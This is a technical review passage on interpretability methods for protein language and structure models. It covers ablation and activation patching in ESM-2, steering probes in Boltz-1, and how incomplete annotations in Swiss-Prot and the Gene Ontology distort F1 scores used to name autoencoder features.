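An ablation removes one component of a model, often by setting its output to zero, and measures how much the final output changes. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used ablation to study one of ESM-2's simplest predictions, that a protein begins with methionine. Cells begin almost every protein this way. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first residue of 63 varied sequences, the 8-million-parameter model ranked methionine first in 57. They then switched off each of the model's six attention parts and six MLPs in turn at the hidden position. Only the last layer's attention part mattered in most sequences, and removing it broke the prediction in 91% of sequences. Removing a single head in that layer (one of several units that move information between positions in parallel) broke it in about 65%.

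Setting a component to zero may give it a value it never takes on a real protein. The model can then fail because its activations are unusual, even if it has lost no information it needs. Activation patching avoids this problem by inserting the component's value from another real run.

1. Run the model on an input for which it succeeds, the clean input, and record its score and activations.
2. Run it on a nearly identical input for which it fails, the corrupted input, and record the same things.
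3. Run the clean input again, but give one component a its value from the corrupted run, and let the model compute everything that follows.
4. Subtract the clean score from the new score.

The result is the component's indirect effect,

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to its corrupted value) − m(clean input),

where m is the score. If the clean score is 0.58 and patching one feature lowers it to 0.53, that feature has an indirect effect of −0.05.

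Researchers can also patch from the successful run into the failing one. Jedryszek and Crook did this with two runs of the same model, hiding the first residue in one and a middle residue in the other. When they copied the hidden residue's last-layer activations from the first run into the second, the model predicted methionine for the middle residue.

Patching into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the prediction, and patching into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the prediction. The results can differ. If two features carry the same information, replacing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

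Interventions also need a control, because almost any edit to the activations has some effect. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ablated features inside ESMFold, a program that predicts structures from ESM-2's activations, and measured the change in later features that the ablated ones seemed to drive. The change was 1.42 times as large as the change from a matched control edit, so the control produced about 70% as much change as the ablation.

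### A contact prediction that switches on

A small classifier that reads ESM-2's attention patterns can predict which residues touch in the folded protein. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested how much of the sequence this takes. They hid all of a protein except two short segments that touch each other, then gradually revealed the residues beside each segment. In some proteins, the predicted contacts stayed close to random until a critical number of residues was visible, and then revealing a few more recovered most of the contacts.

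Such a jump suits activation patching, because the clean and corrupted inputs differ in only a few residues. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, looked through Zhang and colleagues' proteins for cases in which the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 makes the jump, and picked two. They scored each partly hidden sequence X by

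m(X) = Σ P(i touches j | X) / Σ P(i touches j | full sequence),

where both sums run over the residues i of one segment and j of the other. A score of 1 means that the partly hidden sequence yields as much contact probability as the full one.

| Protein | Residues revealed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, an acetyltransferase from the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* | 2 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
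| TOP2, a yeast enzyme that acts on DNA | 4 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

For the features, Nainani and colleagues used the autoencoders from *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, which cover eight layers with 4,096 features each. Each component they patch is one feature at one position in the protein. A protein with about 400 positions has roughly 13 million such pairs, too many to patch one by one, so they estimated each pair's indirect effect from gradients at ten points between its clean and corrupted activations. They ranked the pairs, set all but the top K to their corrupted values, and raised K until the score reached 70% of its clean value. Although the ranking is an estimate, this last step intervenes on the model directly.

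MetXA needed 2,401 pairs, 0.022% of the total, and TOP2 needed 1,801, or 0.015%. These percentages understate the size of the circuits because more than 98% of the pairs are zero in any run. The autoencoders keep only 64 of the 4,096 features active at each position. The circuits make up about 1.4% and 1% of the pairs that can be active at once. That is still a small part of the model's activity, but 2,401 pairs are too many to examine by hand.

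Nainani and colleagues also add back the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, as an error term that nobody can interpret. In layer 8 of TOP2, the error term alone gave a score of 0.59, against a target of 0.60. This left almost nothing for the features to explain, so Nainani and colleagues skipped that layer.

To interpret individual features, they searched one layer at a time for the smallest set of pairs that reaches the target while the rest of the layer has its corrupted values. They measured each feature's importance against the explainable margin, which is the target minus the score from the error term alone. In layer 8 of MetXA, the target is 0.40 and the error term gives 0.255, so the features have to account for the remaining 0.145.

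### Letters in layer 4 and domains later

In layer 4, Nainani and colleagues found features that respond to short patterns in the sequence, which they call motif detectors. Feature 3788, for instance, activates two residues before an isoleucine. At position 131 of MetXA, it is active only in the clean run, where isoleucine 133 is visible. Removing all ten pairs of this type from MetXA's layer 4 circuit reduces the margin by 35%.

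"Motif" has a looser meaning here than it does for HRD. Nine of the ten motif detectors in the MetXA circuit, and all thirteen in the TOP2 circuit, respond to a single amino acid at a fixed distance from the place where they fire. No database records such a pattern, so annotations could neither confirm nor refute these names. Nainani and colleagues tested them with sequence logos instead. They ran 10,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through ESM-2, took the 100 residues (at most one per protein) on which a feature fired most strongly, and lined up the ten amino acids on either side of each. At each position, they computed

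information = log₂ 20 − H − e,

where H is the entropy of the amino acids found there and e is a small correction for sample size. The result is about 4.2 bits if all 100 sequences have the same amino acid and near zero if all twenty are equally common. For every feature with a motif label, the expected amino acid stood out at the expected position.

This test is weaker than it sounds because it uses only the strongest firings, the same ones that suggested the labels. It cannot show how many isoleucines feature 3788 ignores. Reading a logo also takes some judgement. Feature 3351, for example, has a leucine motif in the logos for MetXA but no motif in those for TOP2, although both sets come from the same 10,000 proteins.

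From layer 8 onwards, the named features are domain detectors: the proteins that activate each one most strongly share an InterPro domain. Some detect a domain in the protein's own annotation, such as the α/β hydrolase fold for MetXA or the ATP-splitting domain HATPase_c for TOP2, while others detect domains outside it. Nainani and colleagues removed these two groups of features separately.

| Protein and layer | Pairs in the circuit | Pairs with a domain label | Margin lost without detectors of its own domain | Margin lost without detectors of other domains |
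|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, layer 8 | 11 | 5 | 9.5% (1 pair) | 38.0% (4 pairs) |
| MetXA, layer 12 | 50 | 8 | 7.7% (2 pairs) | 29.1% (6 pairs) |
| TOP2, layer 12 | 18 | 5 | 24.6% (3 pairs) | 1.6% (2 pairs) |
| TOP2, layer 16 | 25 | 6 | 15.6% (6 pairs) | no such pairs |

The MetXA result poses a problem for checking features against annotations. In layer 8, the detectors of other domains are named after FAD/NAD-binding proteins, transketolases and dihydrofolate reductases. InterPro lists none of these domains in MetXA, so all these firings would be false positives in an F1 score. Yet the contact prediction depends on them about four times as much as on the firing that matches InterPro's annotation.

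Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. The dihydrofolate reductase feature fits this idea because it becomes less active when the two extra residues are visible, as expected if more sequence makes a wrong fold less likely. But there are also more detectors of other domains than of MetXA's own. In layer 8, the four pairs for other domains account for a 38% loss and the one pair for MetXA's own domain accounts for 9.5%, so the average loss per pair is the same. In layer 12, the averages are 4.9% for other domains and 3.9% for its own. In TOP2, by contrast, detectors of the protein's own domain account for nearly all the damage. We can't tell which pattern is typical from two proteins that were both chosen because they make the jump.

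The names may also be too narrow. The α/β hydrolase fold alternates strands and helices, as do many domains that bind FAD or NAD. A feature could respond to something these folds share but activate most strongly on FAD/NAD-binding proteins. Nainani and colleagues leave open whether some of their domain features are proxies for short motifs. If they are, the feature fired correctly on MetXA but was mislabeled.

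The other problem is that few of the pairs have a label. In the layer 12 circuit for MetXA, Nainani and colleagues could give a domain label to 8 of the 50 pairs. Those eight account for about 38% of the margin, so most of it comes from pairs without a domain label. Across all six single-layer circuits for the two proteins, 47 of 163 pairs (29%) have a label of any kind. A researcher who looked only at features with an annotation match would have missed most of every circuit.

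### Testing the links and the domain names

Nainani and colleagues used path patching to test whether the motif detectors feed the domain detectors. They set an earlier feature to its corrupted value and recorded the value that a later feature then took. In a new clean run, they set only the later feature to its recorded value and measured the change in the score. Any change must have come through the link between the two features.

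In MetXA, 316 of 1,580 links account for about three quarters of the total effect. Only 28 of the 316 join two named features, and 16 of these run from a motif detector to a domain detector. The α/β hydrolase detector in layer 12 receives four of them. Its strongest named inputs are the transketolase and FAD/NAD features in layer 8, which are much stronger than the layer 8 detector for its own fold. Features named for other domains therefore contribute to recognizing the α/β hydrolase fold, which again suggests that their names are incomplete.

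Nainani and colleagues describe the motif detectors as gating the domain detectors, which would mean that a domain detector stays off whenever its motifs are missing. Path patching shows that the motif detectors make small contributions to the domain detectors, but that doesn't establish gating.

Nainani and colleagues tested the domain names with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen protein with the domain scores higher than a randomly chosen protein without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each protein's score is the feature's mean activation over the 1% of residues where the feature is most active. Long proteins have more chances of a high peak, so they matched the proteins without the domain to those with it by length, in 12 length bins. Averaging over the top 1% also helped with this problem, because the maximum rose with length even in proteins that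 lacked the domain.

The abstract reports that 18 of 23 domain detectors score 0.95 or above. The counts in the running text, 7 of 10 for MetXA and 10 of 13 for TOP2, add up to 17, but the appendix lists 11 such features for TOP2, so 18 appears to be right. The weak scores matter more than this discrepancy, because a feature can be important to the prediction and still have a doubtful name. Two of the three features behind the 38% result in layer 8 score below 0.95 (transketolase at 0.92 and dihydrofolate reductase at 0.86), and one of the ATPase features in TOP2's layer 16 circuit scores only 0.79.

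A high AUROC is also weaker evidence of precision than a high F1, because the test set contains about equal numbers of proteins with and without the domain. Suppose a domain occurs in one protein in 250, and a feature fires on 90% of the proteins with it and 5% of those without. In a balanced test, 95% of its firings are correct, and its AUROC could easily be 0.98. In the whole database, only about 7% are correct. This matters for explaining why a detector fires on MetXA, which lacks the detector's domain. If the detector fires on 5% of unrelated proteins, its firing on MetXA needs no special explanation, though the effect of that firing on the contact prediction still does.

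### A strand direction that Boltz-1 does not use

The clearest case of a decodable property that fails a causal test comes from the structure predictor Boltz-1. The activations in its main part, the Pairformer, form a single representation, with one list of numbers for each residue, and a pair representation, with one for each pair of residues. A separate module then generates the atomic coordinates.

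Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, trained probes on the single representation of 389 proteins to recognise helix, strand and coil, where coil covers everything that is neither helix nor strand. A program that assigns one of these states to every residue of a structure supplied the labels. The weights of each probe define a direction u in activation space, along which residues with the property differ from the rest. Jedryszek and colleagues then steered Boltz-1 on 97 other proteins by adding the direction to the single representation,

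x′ = x + k·s·u,

where s is the typical distance of a residue from the average along u, and k sets the dose. They measured the change in the share of residues that Boltz-1 folds into each state and subtracted the change from a random direction of the same size. They also tried the best autoencoder feature for each state. The table gives the results at the last Pairformer layer, with k = 16.

| Direction | F1 for its own state | Change in that state's share |
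|---|---|---|
| Helix probe | 0.83 | +0.039 |
| Coil probe | 0.88 | +0.061 |
| Strand probe | 0.78 | −0.001 |
| Helix feature | 0.72 | +0.029 |
| Coil feature | 0.71 | +0.001 |
| Strand feature | 0.47 | +0.001 |

About 93% of the residues the strand probe picks out are in strands, but adding the probe's direction turns some helix into coil and produces no extra strand. Jedryszek and colleagues repeated the experiment at 13 layers, using a new direction for each, and the share of strand never rose by more than 0.003 at this dose. The share of coil rose by as much as 0.094 when they edited layer 24. The helix and coil effects are modest on average but several times larger in proteins whose structure Boltz-1 predicts with low confidence.

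The autoencoder features for helix and coil match their labels almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.71, but only the helix feature changes the structure. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from the match alone.

Jedryszek and colleagues explain the strand result by how strands form. A helix is mostly a local arrangement along the chain, but a strand has to bond with a partner strand, so it is a property of residue pairs. They suggest that the pair representation carries this information and that changing the single representation cannot affect it, because information inside the Pairformer flows only from pairs to single residues. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture in the same way. It also reports that Boltz-1 formed beta hairpins (two neighbouring strands joined by a short loop) when the pair representation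 was steered to push residues on opposite sides of a turn towards a distance of 5.5 Å. Liu and colleagues found a similar division in ESMFold. Whether a single residue lies in a strand is easy to read from ESM-2's activations, with an AUROC of 0.96, but whether two paired strands run in the same or opposite directions is easier to read from the pair representation (0.965) than from ESM-2's (0.862). On this account, the direction for strands in Boltz-1's single representation only reflects what the model computes in the pair representation.

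The one-way flow in Boltz-1 is a plausible but untested explanation for the strand probe's failure. Lu and colleagues specified which residues to bring together, but a strand direction in the single representation contains no information about partners, so the probe might fail even if information could flow both ways. ESMFold could be used to separate the two explanations, because its single representation writes into the pair representation throughout the trunk. Adding a strand direction to ESMFold's single representation in an early block should produce strands if the one-way flow is the cause, and should fail if the cause is the missing partner information.

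Adding the helix direction can push the structure towards helix, but Boltz-1 folds helices without it. When Jedryszek and colleagues set every residue's position along the helix or coil direction to its average, the share of that state changed by at most 0.004. They then tried a stronger edit that gave helix, strand and coil residues the same average activations, and the overall amount of helix and coil still hardly changed. An ablation that has no effect is informative only if the researcher has shown that it removed the intended information, and this edit did not remove all of it. In a separate check on similarly edited activations, a non-linear probe could still identify helix residues, with an AUROC of 0.65, down from 0.94. The experiment therefore cannot settle whether Boltz-1 needs that information.

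### Mutations that silence annotated features

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) compares features with laboratory measurements from deep mutational scans instead of the model's output. These scans, like the GB1 experiment, test many mutants of one protein. The researchers trained autoencoders on ESM-2's activations for unmutated proteins and matched the features to residue annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". For each mutation, they counted the positions at which an annotated feature was less active than in the normal protein. Mutations with higher counts caused greater loss of function in the scans. The researchers used no scan data for training.

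This tests whether an annotated feature carries information about function that its label does not already contain. Labels copied by sequence similarity can't provide such a test, because they don't record what happens when a particular amino acid changes. But the test doesn't show whether ESM-2 relies on the feature, because the researchers changed the protein sequence, which changes many activations at once, rather than the feature alone. ESM-2's prediction could depend on other features that the same mutation disturbs. A direct test of reliance would set an annotated feature back to its normal activation in a mutant and check whether ESM-2 then rates the mutation as less harmful.

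The count might also measure how badly a mutation disrupts the activations in general. Replacing a conserved residue with an unusual one probably weakens many features, whether or not they match an annotation. If features that match no annotation predicted the loss of function equally well, the annotation match would not have improved the prediction.

The kinase results are more specific. Across five assays of kinase activity, the silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX, one of the numbered segments of the kinase domain. Damage to this region badly impairs kinases. It lies beyond the HRD and DFG motifs, and the PROSITE kinase rule labels no binding or active site there, only the domain as a whole. The features therefore identified a functionally important region that this rule's residue labels don't single out. General disruption could produce the same pattern if residues in subdomain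 IX are strongly conserved.

### Dependence in the model and function in the cell

A causal test can show that the model's output depends on a feature, which an annotation match cannot. It can rule out representations that the output does not depend on, such as the strand direction in Boltz-1, and it can identify features that a researcher relying on a database comparison would have dismissed, such as the FAD/NAD feature in MetXA. It does not test whether a feature's name is correct. Patching the α/β hydrolase detector, feature 2112 in layer 12, shows that the contact prediction depends on it. The claim that this feature represents the α/β hydrolase fold is still a claim about where it fires, and the evidence for it comes from InterPro.

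It also does not show that the biology works the same way. Nainani and colleagues state that their links are dependencies inside the model and that their work does not address biochemical mechanism. Zhang and colleagues' results show why this caution is necessary. They considered three explanations of how ESM-2 predicts contacts: it has learned the physics of folding, it recognises whole folds, or it stores pairs of short segments that tend to touch. Their masking experiments favoured stored pairs, since a local window of sequence around each segment recovered the contacts best.

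Errors on unusual proteins count against the physics explanation. Cells sometimes skip part of a gene and produce a shortened version of a protein. One shortened human myoglobin lacks two helices, yet ESMFold predicted that the rest would keep almost the same shape, within 0.81 Å. That fold is improbable because it would expose water-avoiding residues that the missing helices normally cover. Many of ESMFold's predictions for the 18 shortened proteins that Zhang and colleagues collected were wrong in the same way, usually with high confidence. AlphaFold2 and OmegaFold made the same mistake, so it isn't peculiar to ESM-2. Patching ESMFold on the shortened myoglobin would presumably find features that the predicted contacts depend on, even though those contacts are unlikely to exist.

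The methionine prediction is a smaller example of the same problem. Jedryszek and Crook traced it to particular attention heads and confirmed by ablation and patching that ESM-2 depends on them. They then hid the first residue of 500 UniProt sequences that begin with some other amino acid, and the model still predicted methionine for most of them. These errors fall in the cases where a biologist would want to know the residue. The model was giving a default answer for the first position and making little use of the rest of the sequence.

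For the kinase domain, ablating the HRD feature in ESM-2 could show that the model needs the feature to predict the catalytic aspartate. Showing that the enzyme needs that aspartate to transfer phosphate requires a mutation such as D274N in Akt1.

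## Missing labels and the scores they distort

The comparison used to name a feature treats every unlabelled residue as a negative. Curators mostly record the properties a protein has and seldom those it lacks, so an unlabelled serine may be one that no kinase phosphorylates or one that nobody has examined. Scoring it as a negative assumes the former, and when that assumption is wrong, a good feature can lose half its F1 or more.

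### Absent records in tests of function prediction

Researchers who evaluate programs for predicting protein function met this problem before anyone extracted features from protein language models. Their main test is CAFA (Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation), a contest held every three years. Research groups submit Gene Ontology terms for a large set of proteins. The organisers wait for curators to add experimental annotations, then score the predictions against those additions. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual wait as four to six months. A correct prediction that nobody confirms in that time counts as an error.

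Waiting longer for annotations to accumulate helps only partly. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth CAFA, in which annotations accumulated for five years. Some proteins that already had experimental annotations gained more of the same broad type. Methods performed worse on these additions than in the traditional tests, and their rankings were less stable. So even a protein with experimental annotations may have functions that nobody has recorded yet.

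In *Gene Ontology*, a guide to the pitfalls of that vocabulary, Gaudet and Dessimoz explain the open-world assumption, under which a missing record is not evidence that a protein lacks a function, because the database is incomplete. Dessimoz, Škunca and Thomas had already applied this principle to CAFA in 2013. The 2020 paper *Benchmarking gene ontology function predictions using negative annotations* develops the same criticism and concludes that CAFA has systematically underestimated precision because its definition of a false positive did not fully allow for missing records.

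Explicit negative records would solve the problem, and the Gene Ontology has a "NOT" qualifier for them. Curators use it mostly when a protein lacks a function that its relatives would lead a biologist to expect. For example, the human pseudokinase STRADA folds into the closed shape of an active kinase, and its negative annotation records that it does not work as one. But fewer than 1% of experimental annotations in UniProt's Gene Ontology collection were negative when Gaudet and Dessimoz wrote. Negative results are harder to establish and publish than positive ones. *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* (Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues, 2014) therefore compared ways of guessing which proteins could serve as negatives.

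A negative result may also hold only under the conditions of one experiment. The plant protein ARR2 has both a positive and a negative annotation for the response to ethylene, from two laboratories that grew their seedlings in different media. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) similarly notes that a laboratory assay can fail, for many reasons, to show an activity that a protein has.

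### When labels are missing at random

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of data positive and unlabelled. The labelled examples are positives, and the unlabelled ones are a mixture of positives and negatives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) defines the label frequency c as the share of true positives that have a label. The simplest assumption is that every true positive has the same chance c of being labelled.

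The effect on F1 follows in a few steps. Suppose a property has T true sites, each a single residue. A feature fires on N residues, and H of these are true sites. Its true precision is p = H/N and its true recall is r = H/T. If curators have recorded a random share c of the sites, then on average the database contains cT sites and the feature fires on cH of them. Therefore

observed precision = cH / N = c·p

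observed recall = cH / cT = r

observed F1 = 2·c·p·r / (c·p + r)

Missing labels reduce precision in proportion to c and leave recall unchanged on average.

If a feature fires on 800 of 1,000 true sites and on 89 other residues, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.85. If curators have recorded only a random 300 of these sites, and the feature fires on 240 of them, its observed precision is 240/889, or 0.27. Recall is still 0.8 (240/300), but F1 falls to 0.40. Of the 649 firings counted as errors, 560 are on true sites that curators have not recorded.

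| Share of sites recorded | Observed precision | Observed recall | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

This feature would pass Simon and Zou's F1 cutoff of 0.5 only if at least about 40% of the sites were on record. Even a perfect feature would pass only if more than a third were. Missing labels may explain why none of the 143 concepts they matched was a helix or strand. Swiss-Prot takes these labels from experimentally characterised regions, and only 7% of its entries link to an experimental structure. If about 7% of helices are on record, a feature that marked every helix perfectly would have a precision of about 0.07 and an F1 of about 0.13.

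Jain and colleagues show how to correct for missing labels. Recall needs no correction if the recorded sites are a random sample. True precision is

precision = α · recall / (share of all residues where the feature fires),

where α is the share of all residues that are true sites. If the 1,000 sites lie among a million residues, α is 0.001, and the formula gives 0.001 × 0.8 / 0.000889 = 0.9. But a researcher who believed that only 400 true sites existed would get 0.36 from the same firings. The correction needs the number of true sites, which is usually unknown.

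AUROC, which Nainani and colleagues used for their domain detectors, is a poor guide to precision when a property is rare, but missing labels affect it much less than they affect precision. It compares the scores of labelled examples with those of all the others, so 700 unrecorded sites among a million residues hardly change it.

### When curators record one subfamily

Curators do not choose what to record at random. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 true sites are on record, but all 300 belong to one well-studied subfamily. One feature fires on all 1,000 sites and nowhere else, and another fires only on the subfamily's 300 sites.

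| Feature | Observed precision | Observed recall | Observed F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Subfamily only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

When annotations label only one subfamily of a protein class, a feature that detects only that subfamily can have a higher F1 score than a feature that detects the whole class. A researcher who picks the feature with the highest F1 will then name the subfamily detector after the whole class. Adding proteins to the test set would not help, because their records would have the same gap.

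*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) explains more generally that the assumption of random recording fails when the true positives fall into subclasses whose proportions differ between the labelled and unlabelled positives, such as 30:70 in one group and 80:20 in the other.

Gaudet and Dessimoz give an example of uneven recording by two groups of curators who annotate mouse proteins, one at UniProt and one at Mouse Genome Informatics. From experiments on mutant mice, the Mouse Genome Informatics group had made 1,170 annotations with the term "in utero embryonic development", and the UniProt group had made four. A feature for proteins involved in embryonic development would look very different depending on which group's annotations a researcher used.

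Atypical members of a class are also more likely to lack a label. Bekker and Davis describe this for medical records, where doctors more often miss a disease that causes few symptoms. Similarly, a program that labels the usual position of a kinase's ATP-binding lysine can miss it in WNK1, where it lies elsewhere. Features that detect only the typical members of a class may therefore score better against Swiss-Prot than they should.

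A researcher can look for this bias. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a test that first picks out the likely positives among the unlabelled examples. If recording was random, the labelled positives should have the same distribution of properties as all the positives. For a feature, one could compare the species, subfamily and length of proteins where it activates on a recorded site with those of proteins where it activates but no site is recorded. If the unrecorded hits lie mostly in a neglected branch of the same family, uneven recording is a likely explanation. Hits scattered over unrelated proteins look more like errors. The test depends on choosing the likely positives well, and using the feature itself to choose them would be circular.

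Uneven recording can make an F1 score too high as well as too low. For example, the feature that fires on 240 of the 300 recorded sites has an observed F1 of 0.40. Its true F1 is 0.85 if it also fires on 80% of the 700 unrecorded sites, 0.55 if it fires on 40% of them, and 0.25 if it fires on none. By the definition of F1, the true score is higher than the observed one only if the feature fires on a share of the unrecorded sites larger than half the observed F1, which is 20% here.

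In *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014) likewise found that new annotations can raise or lower a predictor's F1. In their simulations, F1 changed much less when recall on the new annotations was half that on the old ones than when the two were equal. They consider the lower recall more realistic, because predictors learn from limited and biased annotations. Autoencoder features are not trained on annotations, but researchers select and name them by their scores on recorded sites, which could also make their recall lower on newly annotated sites.

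Despite this, Jiang and colleagues concluded from real annotations that large evaluations of function prediction are "almost surprisingly reliable". That is somewhat reassuring for ranking methods over thousands of proteins and terms, but less so for choosing one feature out of 10,240 for one concept, where missing labels in a single subfamily can change which feature scores highest.

### Helices and strands in Boltz-1

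The size of the effect can be measured where complete labels exist alongside the sparse ones. Jedryszek and colleagues made this comparison in Boltz-1, the structure predictor they also used for the steering experiments. They scored probes for helix and strand against Swiss-Prot's records, which were available for 99 of their proteins. They also scored probes on the same activations against labels for every residue, which they produced by running DSSP, the program used to label residues in the steering experiments, on AlphaFold's predicted structures.

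| | Helix | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against dense labels | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| F1 against Swiss-Prot labels | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Share of apparent errors that are correct by the dense labels | 90% | 61% |
| Share of all unannotated residues in that state | 36% | 10% |

The last row is the control. If the helix probe had picked unannotated residues at random, 36% of its apparent errors would have been in helices. The actual share was 90% (confidence interval 82% to 95%). The share for strand was lower, but six times the base rate.

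These numbers also give a rough estimate of the true precision. Since recall cannot exceed 1, an F1 of 0.41 for helix requires a precision of at least 0.26. If 90% of the remaining firings are also correct, the true precision is at least 0.93. The same calculation for strand gives at least 0.69. Missing labels therefore explain nearly all the apparent helix errors, but a substantial share of the apparent strand errors are real.

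Some of the gap may come from training. Jedryszek and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each concept, so the probes they scored against Swiss-Prot were probably also trained on its labels, with most helices marked as negatives. Bekker and Davis explain that a classifier trained this way still ranks examples correctly if labels are missing at random. If some examples are more likely to be labeled than others, the classifier may learn that bias.

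The dense labels are also predictions. When Jedryszek and colleagues ran DSSP on Boltz-1's own structures instead of AlphaFold's, the helix score changed by 0.06 to 0.08, so disagreement between Boltz-1 and AlphaFold cannot explain a gap of 0.44. This check would miss errors that both models make, but such errors seem unlikely to explain much of the gap for something as basic as a helix.

Jedryszek and colleagues conclude that scores against sparse annotations are lower bounds. This is true of precision if the recorded labels are correct, but not always of F1. The subfamily detector, for example, has an observed F1 of 1.0 and a true F1 of 0.46. In their experiment, dense labels confirmed that the F1 measured against sparse annotations was too low. To conclude this without dense labels, a researcher would have to assume that the probe did reasonably well on the unrecorded residues.

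The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for protein language models. Boltz-1 predicts structure, so it is likely to represent helices well. Also, dense labels are available only for properties that a program can compute from atomic coordinates. No program can correctly label every residue as a phosphorylation site or not, and the records for such sites are the least complete.

### Low scores from a concept spread over several features

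A feature can score badly even against complete labels if the model spreads a concept over several features. Jedryszek and colleagues measured this separately, using the dense labels. At the last Pairformer layer, the best single autoencoder feature for helix had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained on the raw activations. For strand, the scores were 0.51 and 0.82. The single features did worse even though the researchers selected and scored them on the same proteins, which favours them.

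A probe trained on all 2,048 autoencoder features together recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1. So the autoencoder had kept nearly all the information about helices and strands, but no single feature contained all of it. In the module that generates the atomic coordinates, the combined features recovered only about 82%, which suggests that the autoencoder there also lost some of the information.

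Feature splitting lowers recall, while randomly missing labels lower precision and leave recall unchanged. If four features divide the ATP-binding residues among them by protein family, each can have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25. If only a random 30% of the binding sites are also annotated, each feature has a precision of 0.30, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.27, even though it activates only on residues that bind ATP.

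Low recall is therefore a reason to test groups of features together, and low precision with high recall is a reason to examine the apparent errors. In Jedryszek and colleagues' results, recall usually exceeded precision, as expected if labels are missing. But they count recall by domain, as in InterPLM, which to some extent makes recall higher than precision even when the labels are complete. A feature that is too broad also has low precision and high recall.

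### Three kinds of apparent false positive in InterPLM

Simon and Zou examined some of their features' apparent errors and argued that missing labels explained them. The clearest case is the Nudix box, a conserved motif in a family of enzymes that break down nucleotide derivatives. Feature 939 fires on a single conserved amino acid in this motif. Simon and Zou found only one protein that activates the feature strongly but lacks the Swiss-Prot label, UniProt entry B2GFH1. Its sequence around the position where the feature fires looks much like the labelled motifs, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for the protein.

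Feature 436 covers about 80 residues in peptidase S1 domains, which cut other proteins. It also fires in a protein that has no such domain listed in Swiss-Prot but, again, has one in InterPro. In both cases, InterPro confirms that the protein contains the motif or domain. The evidence that the feature fires in the right place is that the region resembles labelled examples.

The evidence for feature 9046 is weaker. The feature fires in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. A description written by a language model emphasises that these enzymes depend on UDP, which carries the sugar. Most of the proteins' entries support this only in text and have no annotated binding sites. One protein has annotated sites for magnesium and the UDP-linked sugar, and Simon and Zou used these to suggest where the sites are in the others. They say that the suggestions need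 further validation.

The language model had received text from the Swiss-Prot entries, so its description is not independent evidence. The feature also fires on residues next to the recorded binding sites, not on the sites themselves. It would therefore score close to zero against binding-site labels even in the annotated protein, so missing labels cannot fully explain a low score. It may be better to describe the feature as marking a conserved part of the pocket, from which a biologist can work out where the binding residues are.

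The preprint's reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked why the Nudix protein had no label. A biologist would normally run BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences, and compare their annotations. The reviewers asked whether that would have failed here and whether an automatic annotation already existed. They thought the features would be especially useful where similarity searches provide no clues. For the glycosyltransferases, they asked whether the proteins were similar in sequence and where the textual evidence was.

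Simon and Zou's confirmation partly answers this objection, because InterPro's signatures are a conventional sequence search and had already found both the Nudix motif and the peptidase domain. This makes the features less impressive as a tool for discovery, but it doesn't weaken the argument that the firings were correct, because the conventional search is the evidence for it. The objection matters more for the glycosyltransferases, where no independent evidence confirms the sites. If the proteins are close relatives, a curator with an alignment would copy binding sites from one to another, and the feature adds little.

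Researchers in function prediction had a similar debate. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* (2013), an independent analysis of the first CAFA, found that methods based on sequence similarity, such as BLAST, had a dominant effect on the results. Comparing a feature's proposed labels with BLAST's would show how many are new.

These cases show that some apparent errors are missing labels, but not how many. Simon and Zou chose them from features that already matched a concept well, where a missing label is the most likely explanation for an apparent error. The missing Nudix label had almost no effect on the score because every other strongly activated protein had the label. Silberg and colleagues identified 491 missing CATH annotations, but that count also doesn't show what share of all apparent errors are missing labels.

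### When "the database is incomplete" is a fair defence

When a feature appears to make many errors, a researcher can always attribute them to an incomplete database, and the labels and firings alone cannot refute this. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that the label frequency is not identifiable without further assumptions. A property may have few labels because it is rare or because curators have recorded little of it. An observed precision of 0.27 is consistent with a true precision of 0.9 if 30% of the sites are on record, 0.5 if 54% are, or 0.27 if all are.

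Gaudet and Dessimoz recommend deleting some annotations, or repeating an analysis on successive database releases, to find out how much a conclusion depends on incompleteness. Deleting annotations is useful for that purpose, but it can't show whether the database was already complete, because deleting half the annotations at random halves the observed precision in either case.

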